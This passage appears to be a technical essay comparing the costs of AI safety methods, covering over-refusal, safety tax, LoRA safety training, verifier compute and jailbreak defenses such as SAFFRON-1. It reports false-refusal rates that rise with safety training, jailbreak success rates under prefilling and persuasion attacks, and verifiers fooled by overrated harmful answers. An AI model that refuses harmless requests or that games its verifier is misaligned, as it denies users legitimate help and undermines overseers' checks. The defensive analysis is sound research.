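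For a safety method, the payer is usually the laboratory, which pays for computation. Users bear the cost of over-refusal, meaning the refusal of harmless requests, and third parties bear much of the harm from unsafe answers. According to *Economic evaluation of interventions for treatment-resistant depression*, an expert panel on cost-effectiveness recommended in 2016 that analysts report both a healthcare and a societal perspective, and list every consequence in an "impact inventory". An inventory for a safety method might look like this:

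| Consequence | Who bears it | Counts for the laboratory? | Counts for society? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | Laboratory | Yes | Yes |
| Refused harmless requests | Users | Only if users leave | Yes |
| Lost capability | Users | Only if users leave | Yes |
| Harm from unsafe answers | Mostly third parties | Only through lawsuits or lost reputation | Yes |
| Fines for unsafe answers | Laboratory | Yes | No, because the money only changes hands |

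Counting the cost of over-refusal can reverse the result of the invented example. Suppose that per million queries the small classifier refuses 12,000 harmless requests, best-of-8 refuses 10,000 and the large classifier refuses 2,000, and that each refusal costs a user 50 cents' worth of time. (These rates are also invented; a later section gives measured rates for deployed classifiers.) The total costs become $8,000 for the small classifier, $11,000 for best-of-8 and $10,000 for the large classifier. The large classifier now dominates best-of-8 outright. Choosing it over the small classifier costs an extra $2,000 and prevents 150 more harmful answers, or $13.33 for each one prevented. That is within the $20 limit, so society would choose the large classifier, while the laboratory would choose the small one.

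The limit may also differ depending on whose losses are counted. A laboratory that counts only its own might pay at most $20 to prevent a harmful answer that does $200 of damage to somebody else. A study should therefore state its perspective. *Perspective and Costing in Cost-Effectiveness Analysis, 1974–2018*, a review of published health economics studies, found that authors often misstated theirs or left it unclear.

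### The safety tax

Lost capability never appears on a bill for computation, but it is a cost, and sometimes the largest one. Researchers call it the alignment tax or safety tax. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces the idea to a 2021 paper by Askell and colleagues. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, define it as

T = max(0, J(θ₀) − J(θ))

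where J is the model's average score on harmless reasoning tasks, θ₀ its weights before safety training and θ its weights afterwards.

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured this loss in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Their main model, s1.1-32B, was an ordinary 32-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained to reason. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned all its weights on 1,000 safety examples in five passes. They tried two datasets. DirectRefusal pairs each harmful question with a short fixed thought and a refusal, while SafeChain supplies long reasoning. They then posed 1,000 new harmful questions and used a moderation model to count the harmful answers. They measured reasoning by the average score on three tests of mathematics and science.

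| Model | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.76% | 16.70% |
| After reasoning training | 63.40% | 60.40% |
| After SafeChain | 56.31% | 30.80% |
| After DirectRefusal | 32.49% | 0.80% |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but it left the model worse at reasoning than it had been before its reasoning training. On eight Nvidia H200 GPUs, the safety training took 0.167 hours with DirectRefusal and 0.245 hours with SafeChain. Even at $5 per GPU-hour, either run would cost less than $10. A comparison that counted only computation would favor DirectRefusal.

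The incremental ratio also works with lost accuracy as the cost. SafeChain lost 0.24 points of reasoning accuracy for each point by which it reduced harmful answers, and DirectRefusal lost 0.52 on average. But going from SafeChain to DirectRefusal lost 0.79 points of accuracy for each further point of safety, so the later reductions lost the most accuracy per point. Results also varied by model. On LIMO-32B, using no safety method dominated SafeChain, which lowered accuracy on the science test from 49.49% to 41.41% and slightly increased harmful answers, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

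### Avoiding most of the tax with LoRA

These losses may come from how the developer fine-tunes rather than from safety training as such. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, tested low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common technique that freezes the original weights and trains a small correction. It replaces a weight matrix W with

W + (α/r) · B · A

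where B has only r columns, A has only r rows and α sets the size of the correction. With r = 1, a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights has about 8,000 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. Earlier research had suggested that refusal depends on one or a few directions inside a model. Xue and Mirzasoleiman found that full fine-tuning changes the weights in many more directions than that, and conjectured that the unnecessary changes damage reasoning.

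They fine-tuned three reasoning models, with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, on DirectRefusal. They ran full fine-tuning for five passes and LoRA for ten, and tested the model after every pass, which gave them a curve for each method. A safety classifier judged the answers to 310 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT test. They measured reasoning on mathematics, science and programming tests, with eight attempts at each question.

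LoRA made the models about as safe as full fine-tuning did and kept their reasoning close to the original level. A rank-1 update (r = 1) was enough to achieve this. Performance still fell slightly in some cases, such as the 14-billion-parameter model on programming, but the 7-billion-parameter model reasoned slightly better than before. The results held on a second safety test.

Some of the apparent loss of reasoning under full fine-tuning was over-refusal. A standard programming test starts the model's answer with a sentence announcing the code. When the fully fine-tuned model had to start the answer itself, it often refused. Xue and Mirzasoleiman removed the sentence because it hid these refusals and stopped the other models from reasoning first.

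The paper includes a simplified mathematical model that indicates when LoRA should work. Both the old skill and the new one are linear maps, and C is the error of a model that has no skill at all. Full fine-tuning learns the new skill perfectly but leaves an error of at least C on the old one. LoRA, if r is large enough to learn the new skill, leaves an error on the old one of at most about

C · (surplus rank) / (effective dimension of the old skill)

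where the surplus is the amount by which r exceeds what the new skill needs. With a surplus of 1, the bound is under 1% of C if the old skill has an effective dimension of 118.5, but 83% of C if it has one of 1.2. The theory therefore predicts that LoRA protects complex skills such as reasoning better than simple ones. Consistent with this, LoRA gave no good trade-off on a 1.5-billion-parameter model that follows instructions but doesn't reason.

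LoRA doesn't necessarily save computation. It skips most of the work of calculating changes to the frozen weights, which reduces training from about 6 FLOPs per parameter per token to about 4. But ten passes over the data with LoRA still take a third more computation than five passes with full fine-tuning. LoRA's advantage in this study is that it preserves capability. Full fine-tuning of a reasoning model is therefore a weak baseline when it is the only one compared with an inference-time method.

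Later work has reduced the loss of reasoning in other ways, sometimes at the users' expense. SAVeR² uses reinforcement learning and removes the part of each safety update that would work against reasoning. On a 7-billion-parameter model, the average score on general tests barely changed, from 65.50 to 64.82. But Sun and colleagues also measured false refusals on harmless prompts, many of which merely resemble harmful ones:

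| 7-billion-parameter model | Safety score | False refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 51.68% | 4.67% |
| SAVeR² with training against over-refusal | 96.05% | 22.33% |
| SAVeR² without it | 98.99% | 47.67% |

False refusals rise by 0.4 points per point of safety gained from the original to the middle row, and by 8.6 points from the middle row to the last. A study that measured only reasoning would report almost no loss of usefulness in either case.

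### Two inference-time methods in the EnchTable study

*ENCHTABLE* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) directly tests the first premise. Its method changes weights before release, so it belongs with the training-time methods, but it doesn't train the model it protects. It starts from a safe model with the same architecture and fine-tunes a copy on harmful answers until the copy loses its safety. The difference between the two sets of weights is a "safety vector". EnchTable then adds a scaled version of this vector to the target model, using a smaller scale in layers where it would interfere with the model's other skills.

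Wu and colleagues compared it with two inference-time methods, SafeDecoding and Self-Reminder, on an 8-billion-parameter programming model. SafeDecoding makes safe tokens more likely and unsafe ones less likely during generation, while Self-Reminder adds a fixed safety instruction to the prompt. The researchers also trained the model with DPO on 20,000 human comparisons, once updating all its weights and once using LoRA. In the table, usefulness is the share of programming problems solved, and the unsafe rate is an average over four sets of harmful questions.

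| Method | Usefulness | Unsafe rate | Time before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0.80 | None |
| SafeDecoding | 0.53 | 0.50 | Not given |
| Self-Reminder | 0.43 | 0.28 | Not given |
| DPO, all weights | 0.60 | 0.26 | 18,112 seconds |
| DPO with LoRA | 0.65 | 0.53 | 9,210 seconds |
| EnchTable | 0.65 | 0.05 | 395 seconds |

The two inference-time methods, SafeDecoding and Self-Reminder, made the model safer but noticeably less useful. The size of the safety gain is uncertain because the paper gives the original unsafe rate as 0.802 in its main results and 0.631 in its appendix. Either way, DPO on all weights beat both methods on safety and usefulness, and EnchTable beat them by more. The first premise fails in this test, so a lower cost alone would not show that either inference-time method was the better choice.

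The DPO runs used four H800 chips, so they took about 20 and 10 GPU-hours, or $40 and $20 at $2 per GPU-hour. EnchTable's prototype ran on one chip, so its 395 seconds would cost about 22 cents at that rate. That low figure depends on having a safe model of the same architecture, which in this case Meta had already paid to train.

Of the two versions of DPO, the LoRA version kept more usefulness but left twice as many unsafe answers, so neither dominates. With more training, the LoRA version might have become as safe as the other while staying more useful, as happened with reasoning models, but one result per version isn't enough to tell. SafeDecoding and Self-Reminder might also do better at other settings.

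### Rare harms and adapting attackers

One objection to matching methods on safety is that an average score can miss rare but severe harms. Two methods might each prevent 95% of harmful answers, while one fails on insults and the other on instructions for making a weapon. Small tests can't rule out such failures. If a model answers all 310 StrongREJECT requests safely, its true failure rate on similar requests could still be about 1%.

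A model that usually answers a harmful prompt safely may still fail if the prompt is repeated. Sun and colleagues tested the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on a set of harmful prompts and found that 94.63% of its answers were safe, but only 88.85% of prompts got a safe answer on all of several attempts. An attacker needs only one success, so the second figure may matter more.

Evaluators can answer the objection by matching methods separately at each level of severity, with targeted tests for the worst harms, or by giving severe harms a larger weight. In the invented example, suppose the 150 additional harmful answers that the large classifier prevents include two severe ones. At $20 each, preventing the other 148 is worth $2,960, which leaves $4,040 of the $7,000 in extra cost. The large classifier is therefore worth buying for the laboratory if preventing each severe answer is worth at least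 $2,020 to it. This calculation depends on an estimate of how many severe answers each method misses, and that estimate will be poor for very rare harms.

Another objection is that researchers measure safety on a fixed set of attacks, but attackers adapt. Xue and Mirzasoleiman left out jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, because they think jailbreaks require other defenses. Wu and colleagues did test jailbreaks. EnchTable kept the unsafe rate below 0.1 when attackers rewrote requests in slang or with misspellings, but the rate on the programming and mathematics models rose to between 0.25 and 0.45 when attackers used misrepresentation, a form of persuasion.

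EnchTable's attack success rate was close to zero against an attack that revises its prompt over up to 20 rounds. The true rate may be higher, because the researchers counted the attack as a failure whenever the answer contained a phrase from a fixed list. The list includes "However" and "do not", which could easily appear in a harmful answer.

A fairer test lets attackers adapt to each method and gives them the same budget of time and queries against each one. The researcher can then match the methods by attack success rate at that budget, and repeat the comparison at a larger budget to see whether the order changes. No test covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, so the comparison should also include the cost of responding to new ones. If a laboratory has to retrain a classifier every month to keep the attack success rate at the matched level, a one-year comparison should include the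 cost of twelve retraining runs.

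## The cost of checking outputs

The claim that inference-time methods are cheaper rests on a third premise, that they cost little per use. In the earlier example, best-of-16 took 13 times the work of a single exchange, before scoring. How much scoring adds depends on the verifier. Some verifiers read an answer once and output a number, while others write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, and that reasoning can be longer than the answer.

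### A formula for the cost of verification

Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, derive a simple formula for verifiers that write. Suppose a model with P parameters writes S answers to a question, each T_S tokens long. The same model then writes V verifications of each answer, each T_V tokens long. At 2P FLOPs per token, the total is

2P · (S · T_S + S · V · T_V)

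Dividing by 2P · T_S, the cost of writing one answer, gives

C = S(1 + λV)

where λ = T_V / T_S is the length of a verification relative to an answer. C is the cost of the whole procedure in units of one answer. With 4 answers, 32 verifications of each, and verifications twice as long as answers, C = 4 × (1 + 2 × 32) = 260. Without verification it would be 4. Anyone who compared methods by the number of answers alone would miss 256 of the 260 units.

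If the verifier and the main model differ in size, one can multiply λ by the verifier's parameter count divided by the main model's. The formula also works for a verifier that only reads, with V = 1 and λ as the length of the text it reads. In the best-of-16 example, a reward model as large as the main model reads 16 answers of 400 tokens, each with its 100-token prompt. That adds 8,000 tokens to the 6,500 that the main model processes, so the procedure takes 29 times the compute of one exchange, compared with 13 times without the reward model. If the main model has 8 billion parameters and the reward model has 1 billion, the procedure takes 15 times the compute.

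The formula omits the text that verifiers have to read in addition to what they write. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) gives token counts for a verifier that checks mathematical solutions and either certifies an answer or declines to. The verifier wrote an average of 44,761 tokens per problem and read 71,628. A single attempt at solving the problem used 5,284 written tokens and 795 read tokens. The verifier therefore wrote about as many tokens as 8 attempts, but its total was equal to about 19 attempts. The total is the better estimate of computation because a model uses about the same number of FLOPs to read a token as to write one. The verifier's certified answers were right in 92 of 105 cases. When eight attempts all agreed, the answer was right in 29 of 35 cases, which is less than 5 percentage points lower.

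### Written verification against majority voting

Singhi and colleagues used their formula to compare a written verifier with majority voting, also known as self-consistency. Majority voting has the model answer the same question many times and picks the most common final answer. It needs no verifier, so its cost is S.

Their main test used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 128 problems drawn at random from MATH, a collection of high-school competition problems. The verifier was a copy of the same model that they had fine-tuned to check solutions step by step. It wrote up to 32 verifications of each solution, and they selected the solution with the highest average verdict. They allowed 1,024 tokens for a solution and 2,048 for a verification, and therefore set λ to 2. This value is the ratio of the token limits, so the ratio of actual lengths may have been different.

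The verifier looked better when both methods used the same number of solutions. With 32 verifications per solution, it needed only a quarter as many solutions to match majority voting. But each verified solution took 65 units of computation, so the verifier still used about 16 times as much computation. Singhi and colleagues then compared the methods at equal computation, trying different numbers of verifications, and found that majority voting was better at low compute budgets. The verifier needed 8 times as much computation to match it, and 128 times as much to beat its best result by 3.8%, which is at most about five of the 128 problems.

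The same pattern appeared with other models and on other tests, including AIME, a harder mathematics competition, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. A "prompted" verifier is the main model instructed to check the solution, without fine-tuning for the task.

| Model, verifier and test | Computation to match voting | Gain over voting at a high budget | Computation for that gain |
|---|---|---|---|
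| Llama 8B, fine-tuned, MATH | 8 times | 3.8% | 128 times |
| Qwen 7B, fine-tuned, MATH | 64 times | 5.4% | 512 times |
| Llama 8B, fine-tuned, AIME 2024 | 16 times | Almost double | 256 times |
| Llama 70B, prompted, MATH | 4 times | 1.7% | 64 times |
| QwQ-32B, prompted, AIME 2025 | 4 times | 2.5% | 16 times |
| Llama 70B, prompted, GPQA | Not given | 2.5% | 256 times |

Written verification helped most on hard problems, where right answers are often too rare to win a vote. The division of the budget, C, between solutions and verifications also mattered. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the best number of solutions grew as C^0.57 and the best number of verifications per solution as C^0.39. A tenfold increase in budget should therefore be spent on about 3.7 times as many solutions and 2.5 times as many verifications of each.

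C covers only the work done at each use, so it leaves out the one-time work of training the verifier. For that training, the researchers had Llama write 4 solutions to each of 7,500 problems, then GPT-4o, a stronger model, write 4 verifications of each solution, 120,000 in all. Once trained, the verifier matched the accuracy of a prompted one with up to 16 times less computation per use.

### Verifiers that only read

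A small scorer can check a model's outputs with little extra compute. In *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) had a 32-billion-parameter model write 32 solutions to each AIME 2025 problem, which took 2.0 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs per problem. Their 1.5-billion-parameter scorer used 4.1 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs to score all 32, or 2% as much. It read only the final write-up of each solution and skipped the long reasoning. A verifier that was based on the same 32-billion-parameter model and wrote out its checks used 3.1 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs to check each solution once. That is more compute than writing the solutions took, and about 76 times what the small scorer used.

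But when the small scorer picked the winner by itself, it did worse than majority voting:

| Method, AIME 2025 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One solution | 51.9% |
| Best-of-32 with the small scorer | 60.8% |
| Majority vote of 32 | 66.6% |
| Vote and scores combined | 69.1% |

The combined method groups solutions by their final answer, averages the scores in each group and subtracts a penalty from the averages of small groups. It was also better than written verification for budgets up to 2.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs, but not above that, where written verification with two checks per solution was better.

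Some studies use larger verifiers. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) includes a test in which a 7-billion-parameter verifier guides a 3-billion-parameter model. The paper's estimate of computation counts two copies of a verifier as 8 billion parameters instead of 14 billion, assuming that they share most of their layers. The paper acknowledges that the software used in the experiments ran the copies separately, so the estimate is for a system that needs less computation than the one that produced the results.

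Prices complicate the comparison further. *VeriHarness* (2026) uses list prices to compare ways of checking long tasks carried out by AI agents. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, the paper's method cost $1.44 per task, a tenth as much as a rival verifier. With Claude Opus 4.8, it cost $3.92, about half as much as the same rival. Majority voting with Opus cost about twice as much as the paper's method because the model had to read ten long attempts in one prompt.

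Extra checks may also add nothing. *Mid-Harness* (2026) tested agents on 98 programming tasks with three runs each. Using five verifier responses per comparison instead of one produced five times as much verifier text, but the success rate fell from 57.1% to 53.4%. This drop of 11 runs in 294 could be chance, but it gives no reason to generate the additional responses. Letting a different verifier think at length before answering did improve the success rate, while also producing nearly five times as much text.

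As in rejection sampling, a developer can instead do the checking before release. *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) trains a model on its own answers after the model has checked them. In most settings this worked better than running the same checks at each use, and the trained model needs only one call per question. Checking at each use took eight answers per question, with a verification setting of five. If that setting means five verifications of each answer, and each verification is as long as an answer, the formula gives 48 units per question.

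### Why safety has no majority vote

Written verification looked compute-heavy next to majority voting, which did well with no compute beyond generating the answers. Safety work has no close equivalent to majority voting. A program can tell whether two solutions to a math problem end in the same number, but two good replies to someone in distress may share hardly a sentence. *SAFFRON-1* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2025) makes this point to explain why search methods that help with reasoning can fail in safety.

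A service could still take a majority vote on a yes-or-no question, such as whether to refuse. Voting works in mathematics when right answers agree more often than wrong ones. But if a jailbreak succeeds on most attempts, most of the model's answers are harmful, and the vote will favor them. A verifier might still find the rare safe answer.

The factor of 8 therefore doesn't apply to safety, because it comes from a comparison with a kind of competing method that safety mostly lacks. The formula and the warning against comparing methods at equal numbers of answers still apply.

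### Tree search in SAFFRON-1

Qiu and colleagues tested several ways of using a verifier against jailbreaks. They used Llama 3 8B as the main model and Llama Guard 3 1B, a safety classifier, as the verifier. The attack controlled the start of the model's reply, and the model then wrote at most 32 more tokens. The researchers measured the attack success rate, the share of adversarial prompts that draw out a harmful answer, and counted computation in TFLOP (10¹² FLOPs).

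They compared best-of-N with two kinds of tree search, which score unfinished answers and continue the promising ones. Beam search keeps several partial answers and extends those with the best scores. Monte Carlo tree search tries out possible continuations to decide which partial answer to extend. Both have done well on reasoning tasks, but here they did worse than best-of-N. With about 90 TFLOP per prompt, the attack success rate was around 0.5 for best-of-N, 0.7 for beam search and 0.8 for Monte Carlo tree search.

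Tree search uses much of its compute on the verifier. Best-of-N calls the verifier once per finished answer. A search that scores four candidates for each of 32 tokens calls it 128 times. The verifier has an eighth as many parameters as the main model, so four calls per token add half the compute of generating the token if the verifier doesn't have to reread the earlier text, and much more if it does.

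To reduce the number of calls, Qiu and colleagues trained a verifier that rates every possible next token in one call. An ordinary verifier R takes a text s followed by a token a and returns one score, R(sa). The new verifier M takes only s and returns a list of scores, one for each token in the vocabulary. Training minimizes

(M(s)_a − R(sa))²

where a is the token that actually came next in the training text. The researchers computed about 4 million such scores in advance with Llama Guard and then fine-tuned a copy of Llama Guard with LoRA to predict them. Some tokens never occur in the training text, which makes M's scores for them unreliable, so the search excludes those tokens. It also stores the calculations for shared beginnings of answers, so that it doesn't have to repeat them.

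The resulting method, SAFFRON-1, had the lowest attack success rates on two sets of harmful prompts when every defense had the same computation as best-of-32:

| Method | Ai2 Refusals | Harmful HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 0.660 | 0.897 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 0.435 | 0.794 |
| Beam search | 0.415 | 0.758 |
| Best-of-32 | 0.285 | 0.582 |
| SAFFRON-1 | 0.175 | 0.409 |

SAFFRON-1 needed about 60 TFLOP per query to bring the attack success rate down to about 0.4, while the best competing method needed about 190. If the training texts averaged 64 tokens, computing the scores and fine-tuning the new verifier took about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, or only five dollars at the training price used earlier. The saving of 130 TFLOP per query offsets this training compute after about 12,000 queries.

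The defense still uses much more compute per reply than no defense. If a prompt and its short reply total 100 tokens, an undefended reply takes 1.6 TFLOP and a defended one takes 60 TFLOP, nearly 40 times as much. An operator could reduce total compute by defending only suspicious queries, and could generate the candidates in parallel to shorten the wait. But at 60 TFLOP per reply, the attack still succeeds four times in ten. Keeping 64 partial answers at once lowered the success rate only to 0.336.

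These rates are far worse than the number of samples would suggest. If every attack had an 89.7% chance of success on each attempt, all 32 answers would be harmful for only 3% of prompts, and a perfect verifier would find a safe answer for the rest. But best-of-32 failed on 58%. Either some attacks succeed almost every time, or the verifier often chose a harmful answer over a safe one, or both. The published rates don't show how much each contributed.

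They also don't show whether an inference-time method is cheaper than training. Qiu and colleagues compared SAFFRON-1 with DeepAlign, a training-time defense against the same attack, but only on the wording of the answers. DeepAlign's refusals were repetitive, with 77% starting with the same sentence, while SAFFRON-1's were more varied and sometimes more helpful. A cost comparison would also need DeepAlign's attack success rate and training cost.

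### An efficiency score with an arbitrary limit

Qiu and colleagues also argue that more searching makes tree search less efficient. To show this, they define a score,

efficiency = log(limit / TFLOP) / attack success rate

where the limit is an upper bound on computation that the researcher chooses. They used 500 TFLOP for beam search and 100 for Monte Carlo tree search. "Children" are the continuations that beam search tries for each partial answer, and "lookahead" is how many steps ahead Monte Carlo tree search explores.

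| Method | TFLOP | Attack success rate | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search, 2 children | 122.12 | 0.781 | 1.804 |
| Beam search, 4 children | 319.54 | 0.562 | 0.796 |
| Monte Carlo, no lookahead | 80.70 | 0.906 | 0.237 |
| Monte Carlo, lookahead of 2 | 86.92 | 0.875 | 0.160 |

The published scores match the formula with natural logarithms. On this measure, two children look more than twice as efficient as four. But that ranking depends on the limit. The two scores are equal when

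log(limit / 122.12) / 0.781 = log(limit / 319.54) / 0.562

which happens at a limit of about 3,770 TFLOP. Above that, four children have the better score:

| Limit | 2 children | 4 children |
|---|---|---|
| 500 TFLOP | 1.80 | 0.80 |
| 3,770 TFLOP | 4.39 | 4.39 |
| 10,000 TFLOP | 5.64 | 6.13 |

Raising the limit adds the same amount to both logarithms, but dividing by the attack success rate then raises the safer method's score by more. The experiment gives no reason to choose 500 over 10,000, so the score can't establish which setting is more efficient. The ranking for lookahead also reverses, at about 700 TFLOP. The two attack success rates in that comparison differ by only one prompt, with 29 and 28 successes out of 32.

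Using a different limit for each method also prevents comparisons between them. With a limit of 500 for both methods, Monte Carlo tree search without lookahead would score 2.01 and beat both versions of beam search, although it stops the fewest attacks. Using no defense, which takes 1.6 TFLOP and has an attack success rate of 0.897, would score even higher, at 6.4.

The incremental ratio from the previous section needs no limit. Going from two children to four adds 197 TFLOP and lowers the attack success rate by 21.9 percentage points, or 9 TFLOP per point. Going from no defense to two children adds about 120 TFLOP and lowers the rate by 11.6 points, or 10 TFLOP per point. This comparison is rough, because the undefended rate comes from the full set of prompts and the other rates come from a tenth of them, but it gives no sign that the additional searching was less efficient. We can be more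 confident that best-of-N beats tree search, because that finding compares attack success rates at the same computation and doesn't use the score.

### Answers that fool the verifier

If the verifier is imperfect, drawing more samples can make a system less safe as well as more expensive to run. More samples increase the chance of finding a good answer, but also of finding a bad one that the verifier overrates.

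Suppose that half of a model's answers to a certain prompt are harmful and the verifier recognizes them. Another 49% are safe. The last 1% are harmful, but the verifier scores them above all the safe ones. Best-of-N then returns a harmful answer if the sample contains any of that 1%, or if it contains nothing but recognizably harmful answers. The probability is

1 − 0.99^N + 0.5^N

| N | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
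|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers returned | 51% | 27% | 10% | 7% | 8% | 15% | 28% | 47% |

The best choice is N = 6 samples. At N = 64, the system costs more than ten times as much and is almost as unsafe as with one sample.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the winning bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item. They describe it with a formula. Let u be the percentile of an answer's score among all the model's answers, and q(u) the average true quality of answers at that percentile. Best-of-N then has an expected quality of

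f(N) = ∫₀¹ q(u) · N · u^(N−1) du

As N grows, the factor N · u^(N−1) puts more weight on the highest percentiles, so the result depends more on the quality of the answers the verifier scores highest. Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, f either moves in one direction or changes direction exactly once, so quality can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. A developer can find the best N by searching for the turning point, but this requires a sample of answers with trustworthy ratings, perhaps from a more expensive judge, which adds a fixed cost for calibration.

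Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, explain when the decline begins. Suppose the scores of right and wrong answers follow normal distributions with means μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w. If right answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, the best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at about

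N* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) )

N* is about 23 when the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations differ by 0.4. If the standard deviations differ by 0.3, N* is about 260. A small error in estimating the standard deviations can change the recommended number of samples tenfold.

Yano and colleagues used several highly ranked reward models to score 10,000 answers to each of 2,878 combinations of problem and model. Right answers had higher average scores, and wrong answers' scores often varied more. The researchers also built a rule that estimates N* from the scores during sampling and stops once it has passed that point. Where more sampling would have reduced quality, the rule improved accuracy and saved computation. So far, it has been tested only on problems with definite right answers. A developer could use it for safety only if the scores of safe and harmful answers formed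 two recognizable groups.

The decline can be large. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) tested best-of-N with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and a public reward model. On grade-school math problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at N = 512. On a set of harder and more varied reasoning problems, it fell from a peak of 17.3% to 1.7%. They reduced the decline by subtracting a penalty from the scores of unusual answers. A small network learns to predict the reward model's internal calculations on typical answers, and the penalty is the size of its prediction error. With the penalty, accuracy at N = 512 was 81.1% on the math problems and 11.0% on the harder ones. Computing the penalty takes about as much compute as scoring the answers, so it roughly doubles the compute used for verification. On the harder problems, using the penalty alone, without the reward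 model, raised accuracy to 22.1%, so a poor reward model was part of the problem there.

Those tests measured accuracy. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured safety directly, using simulated robots. A model proposed N possible movements, and a verifier predicted the outcome of each and chose the best. The researchers deliberately introduced errors into the verifier's predictions. In one group of tasks that required the robot to avoid harming people, the share of episodes with safety violations rose from 10% (5 of 50) to 18% (9 of 50) as N increased from 30 to 75. The researchers selected this group because it showed the effect strongly.

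A more controlled test used the same saved situations and had the verifier choose first from 5 of the proposed movements and then from all 75. The verifier rejected every movement it predicted to be unsafe, but the number of unsafe movements it chose rose from 95 to 161. Stricter filtering wouldn't have removed these unsafe movements, because the verifier had predicted that they were safe.

Over all 60 tasks, violations still fell slightly between N = 1 and N = 75, from 10.3% to 9.1%. With a perfect verifier, they fell to 4.5%. The verifier's errors therefore prevented about four-fifths of the possible improvement, though the operator paid for 75 proposals either way. In such a case, a developer may gain more by paying once for a better verifier than by paying for more samples at each use.

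## Delay and hardware use

An inference-time method that needs fewer FLOPs than another can still be slower or more expensive each time it is used. A FLOP count leaves out the time chips spend waiting for data, but that time adds to the delay users notice, and a laboratory that pays for chips by the hour pays for it too.

*The Efficiency Misnomer* (Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues, 2021), an early statement of this problem, showed that models can rank differently when researchers measure efficiency by speed instead of FLOPs or parameters. It compared two image-recognition models that needed similar numbers of FLOPs, one with many layers and one with wide layers. The deep model looked clearly better when compared by FLOPs but not when compared by speed, because layers have to run one after another, while the work inside a wide layer can run in parallel. The paper advises researchers to report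 every available measure of cost and to limit claims about efficiency to the setup they tested.

Latency is the delay a user experiences, and throughput is the amount of work a system finishes per second. If a chip processes a batch of 100 examples in one second, its throughput is 100 examples per second, but each user waits the full second. The laboratory's bill depends mostly on throughput.

### Why writing takes longer than reading

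Current language model systems handle a request in two phases, called prefill and decode (Ma and Patterson, *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, 2026). The model processes the whole prompt at once during prefill, then writes one token at a time during decode. Every decode step requires the chip to load all the model's weights from memory (*Scaling Inference Prefill with High-Radix Photonic Interconnects*, 2026), so the speed of writing depends on memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can read its memory. According to Ma and Patterson, the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's chips (at 64-bit precision) rose 80-fold from 2012 to 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold.

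The 8-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples takes up 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. An A100 chip reads roughly 2 trillion bytes per second, so loading the weights once takes 8 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one token takes only 0.05 milliseconds at the chip's peak speed. A chip that serves one user at a time therefore spends over 99% of its time waiting for memory, and a 400-token answer takes 3.2 seconds.

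A verifier that only reads can process a finished text all at once, as in prefill. If it is as large as the main model, reading the 500-token exchange takes 8 × 10¹² FLOPs, more than the 6.4 × 10¹² the main model used to write the answer. But at 40% of the chip's peak speed, the reading takes 0.065 seconds, a fiftieth of the time it took to write the answer. A verifier that writes out its reasoning does not get this speedup.

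Batching lets a chip use the waiting time. If it writes B answers together, it loads the weights once per step for all of them, and each step takes about

max( 2P / W, 2P · B / F )

seconds, where P is the number of parameters, W the bytes the chip reads per second and F the FLOPs it performs per second. The two terms are equal when B = F / W, or about 155 for the A100 at peak speed. Below that number, additional answers take little additional time.

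The formula leaves out the key-value cache, the stored calculations for earlier tokens that the model reads at every step. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that batching doesn't reduce this memory traffic, because each answer has its own cache. *LaMoSys3.5D* (2025), a chip-design paper, reports that larger batches use the hardware better but need more memory. In Llama 3 8B, the cache takes about 0.13 megabytes per token. Sixteen answers of 500 tokens each need about 1 gigabyte, which is small compared with 16 gigabytes of weights, but sixteen chains of reasoning of 10,000 tokens each need 21 gigabytes.

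Batching also changes the price of an answer. At $1.50 an hour, an A100 that generates one answer at a time costs about $1.30 per thousand answers. If it generates 64 at a time, the batch takes about 4.5 seconds, including prompt processing, and a thousand answers cost about 3 cents. The FLOPs per answer are the same in both cases, so a price per query means little without the batch size.

### Four ways to arrange the work

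A safety method can affect three kinds of delay. Time to first token is how long a user waits before any text appears, and total time is how long the whole answer takes. The third is the delay for the slowest 1% of requests, which operators track because an average can hide very long waits.

The table shows idealized delays for the same model on an otherwise idle A100. The verifier or safety check is as large as the main model, and the check that runs during streaming uses a second chip.

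| Arrangement | First text appears | Answer complete | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, no check | 0.01 seconds | 3.2 seconds | 1 |
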